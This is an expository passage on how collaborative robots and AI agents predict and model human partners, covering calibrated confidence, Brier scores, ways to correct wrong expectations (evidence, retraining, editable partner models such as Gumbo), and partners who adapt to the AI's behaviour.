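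Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated robot. In one setting, the people had to walk around spilt coffee that the robot didn't know about. The robot that adjusted its confidence in its predictions almost always kept a safe distance, while the two robots with fixed confidence, one high and one low, came closer to the person. The adjusting robot also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a place missing from the robot's list, the adjusting robot was several seconds faster than the others and about as safe. When the robot's model of the person was right from the start, all three robots did about equally well.

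Low confidence is safer than misplaced confidence, but it isn't the same as a correct expectation. For the person who accepts 70 parts out of 100, lowering the forecast from 0.9 to 0.5 would leave the Brier score unchanged at 0.25. The robot would act more safely, though, because at a forecast of 0.5 it no longer risks an interruption that would lose 5 points.

Later versions also track where the person might be going. If someone turns from the shelf towards the sink, a robot that has both listed as possible destinations can switch its prediction to the sink. It needs to lower its confidence only if none of the listed destinations fits. Doing this for several people at once used to be too slow for a robot moving at normal speed. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible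 futures in parallel on a graphics processor. Their robot updated its predictions 125 times a second and moved safely among several people with different destinations.

### Ways to correct a wrong expectation

Besides editing activations, designers can give the AI more evidence, retrain it, or keep its model of the partner somewhere people can change it.

More evidence is the simplest remedy, but how well it works depends on how firmly the AI holds its expectation. Suppose a robot puts the probability that its partner will accept an offer at 0.9, based on 20 earlier offers, of which people accepted 18. If the partner then accepts 70 of the next 100, the robot's estimate should fall to 88/120, or 0.73. If the 0.9 were based on 1,000 earlier offers, the same evidence would lower it only to 0.88. That small change is reasonable when most of the evidence comes from other, cooperative people,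 so the remedy is to give more weight to evidence about the individual.

Evidence can also make a weak model perform worse. In the housework experiment, pooling knowledge about objects cut the smallest Llama model's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect the model couldn't identify which of the newly listed objects its partner was already dealing with.

Retraining changes the weights, so the correction lasts, but it takes more data and the new pattern may not carry over to new situations. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* gives both drawbacks as reasons not to rely on weights alone. Its model, LongNAP, is trained to write notes about a user, look up the relevant ones later and predict from them. LongNAP scored 79% higher than models only fine-tuned on users' actions.

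Better teamwork after retraining doesn't prove that the AI's expectation of its partner has improved. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each Overcooked kitchen, trained a simple imitator on some of them, then trained agents to work with it. These agents did better with real people than agents that had trained with copies of themselves, even though the imitator was much worse at predicting those people than at predicting the simulated players in earlier tests. An agent that planned ahead using the imitator's exact moves had an advantage in simulation only when its partner was that same imitator. An AI needs accurate predictions if it relies heavily on their details, but it may not if it has only learned to cope with clumsy partners.

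A separate partner model stores expectations in a form people can read. Gumbo stores its assumptions as sentences, each with a confidence, the observations behind it and a rate at which it goes out of date. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, it might record with confidence 1.0 that the user is invited and with confidence 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Users can edit, delete or add sentences. In one demonstration, a language model that could read these sentences advised against watching a film because the user had a deadline. After every mention of the deadline was deleted, it recommended films. This was a single case, and the user was one of the system's designers.

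Tisnikar and colleagues' program stores a more lasting kind of information about the partner, namely what they can and cannot do. If someone keeps leaving a heavy box for the robot, they may be unable to lift it or may prefer other jobs. The program simulates how a task would go under each possible set of abilities and keeps the sets whose simulations resemble what happened. These estimates carry over to new tasks, since a person who can't lift the box can't lift a full drawer either. With the recorded human players, the estimates were much better when the program compared each person with several plausible plans instead of a single best one. The program never used these estimates to work with the people live.

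Mirsky and colleagues recommend using language models to propose interpretations of a partner and keeping an explicit record of the evidence, uncertainty and history for each. They also note that a person's correction can be ambiguous. "Not now" may refer to this hinge, the robot's guess about the next step, or being interrupted at all, and each meaning requires changing a different entry in the record.

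The obvious weakness of a separate model of the partner is that the AI may not act on it. A language model can read "accepts 70% of parts" and still behave as though the figure were 90%, because of what it learned in training. The comparison of the probe's reading with what the robot and the person do applies here too, with the written entry replacing the probe's reading.

### Partners who adapt

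So far we have treated the person's behaviour as independent of the AI's, but people watch the AI and respond to it. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person and an AI who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, with the person nearer the hydrant. An AI that expects the person to go for the hydrant whatever the AI does will take the long route to the extinguisher. If the AI heads for the hydrant instead, the person can see this and fetch the extinguisher, and the pair finishes sooner.

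Yu and colleagues modelled how people infer an AI's goal from its movements and trained agents that took these inferences into account. In experiments with about 1,000 people in total, these agents did better with human partners than agents that treated people's behaviour as fixed. In such cases, the AI's expectation of the person should depend on its own actions. For example, it should expect the person to fetch the extinguisher if it goes towards the hydrant.

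Adaptation can also make a prediction come true. Suppose that a person takes 90% of parts when the robot holds them right in front of their hands, partly to get them out of the way, and 50% when the robot puts them down at the edge of the bench. If a robot that expects 90% holds each part out, and one that expects 50% puts each part down, both predictions come true. Both robots are then perfectly calibrated with the same person and have no reason to change, even though the first may be annoying that person.

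Scoring predictions separately for each way of offering, as with the tests in a PSR, exposes this mistake only if the robot sometimes offers the part in a way it normally wouldn't. For instance, the robot could choose between the two ways at random on one offer in ten, and the researchers could score only its predictions on those offers. If the first robot still expects 0.9 when it puts the part down, it has mistaken the effect of its own behaviour for a fact about the person.

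Testing predictions on recorded behavior keeps the AI's actions from affecting what its partner does, but it also can't show what that effect would be. The people in Fisac and colleagues' recordings could not react to a robot that existed only in the replay, and LongNAP predicted phone use that had already happened. An assistant that opened the predicted app for its user would change what the user did next.

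People also change over time. The 70 acceptances might consist of 45 in the first 50 offers and 25 in the last 50, because the person grew tired of being interrupted. The forecast of 0.9 would then have matched the acceptance rate exactly in the first half, with a Brier score of 0.09, and been far too high in the second, with a score of 0.41. The average is still 0.25. If an engineer saw only the total and corrected the expectation to 0.7, it would still be too high, because the person now accepts only half of the robot's offers.
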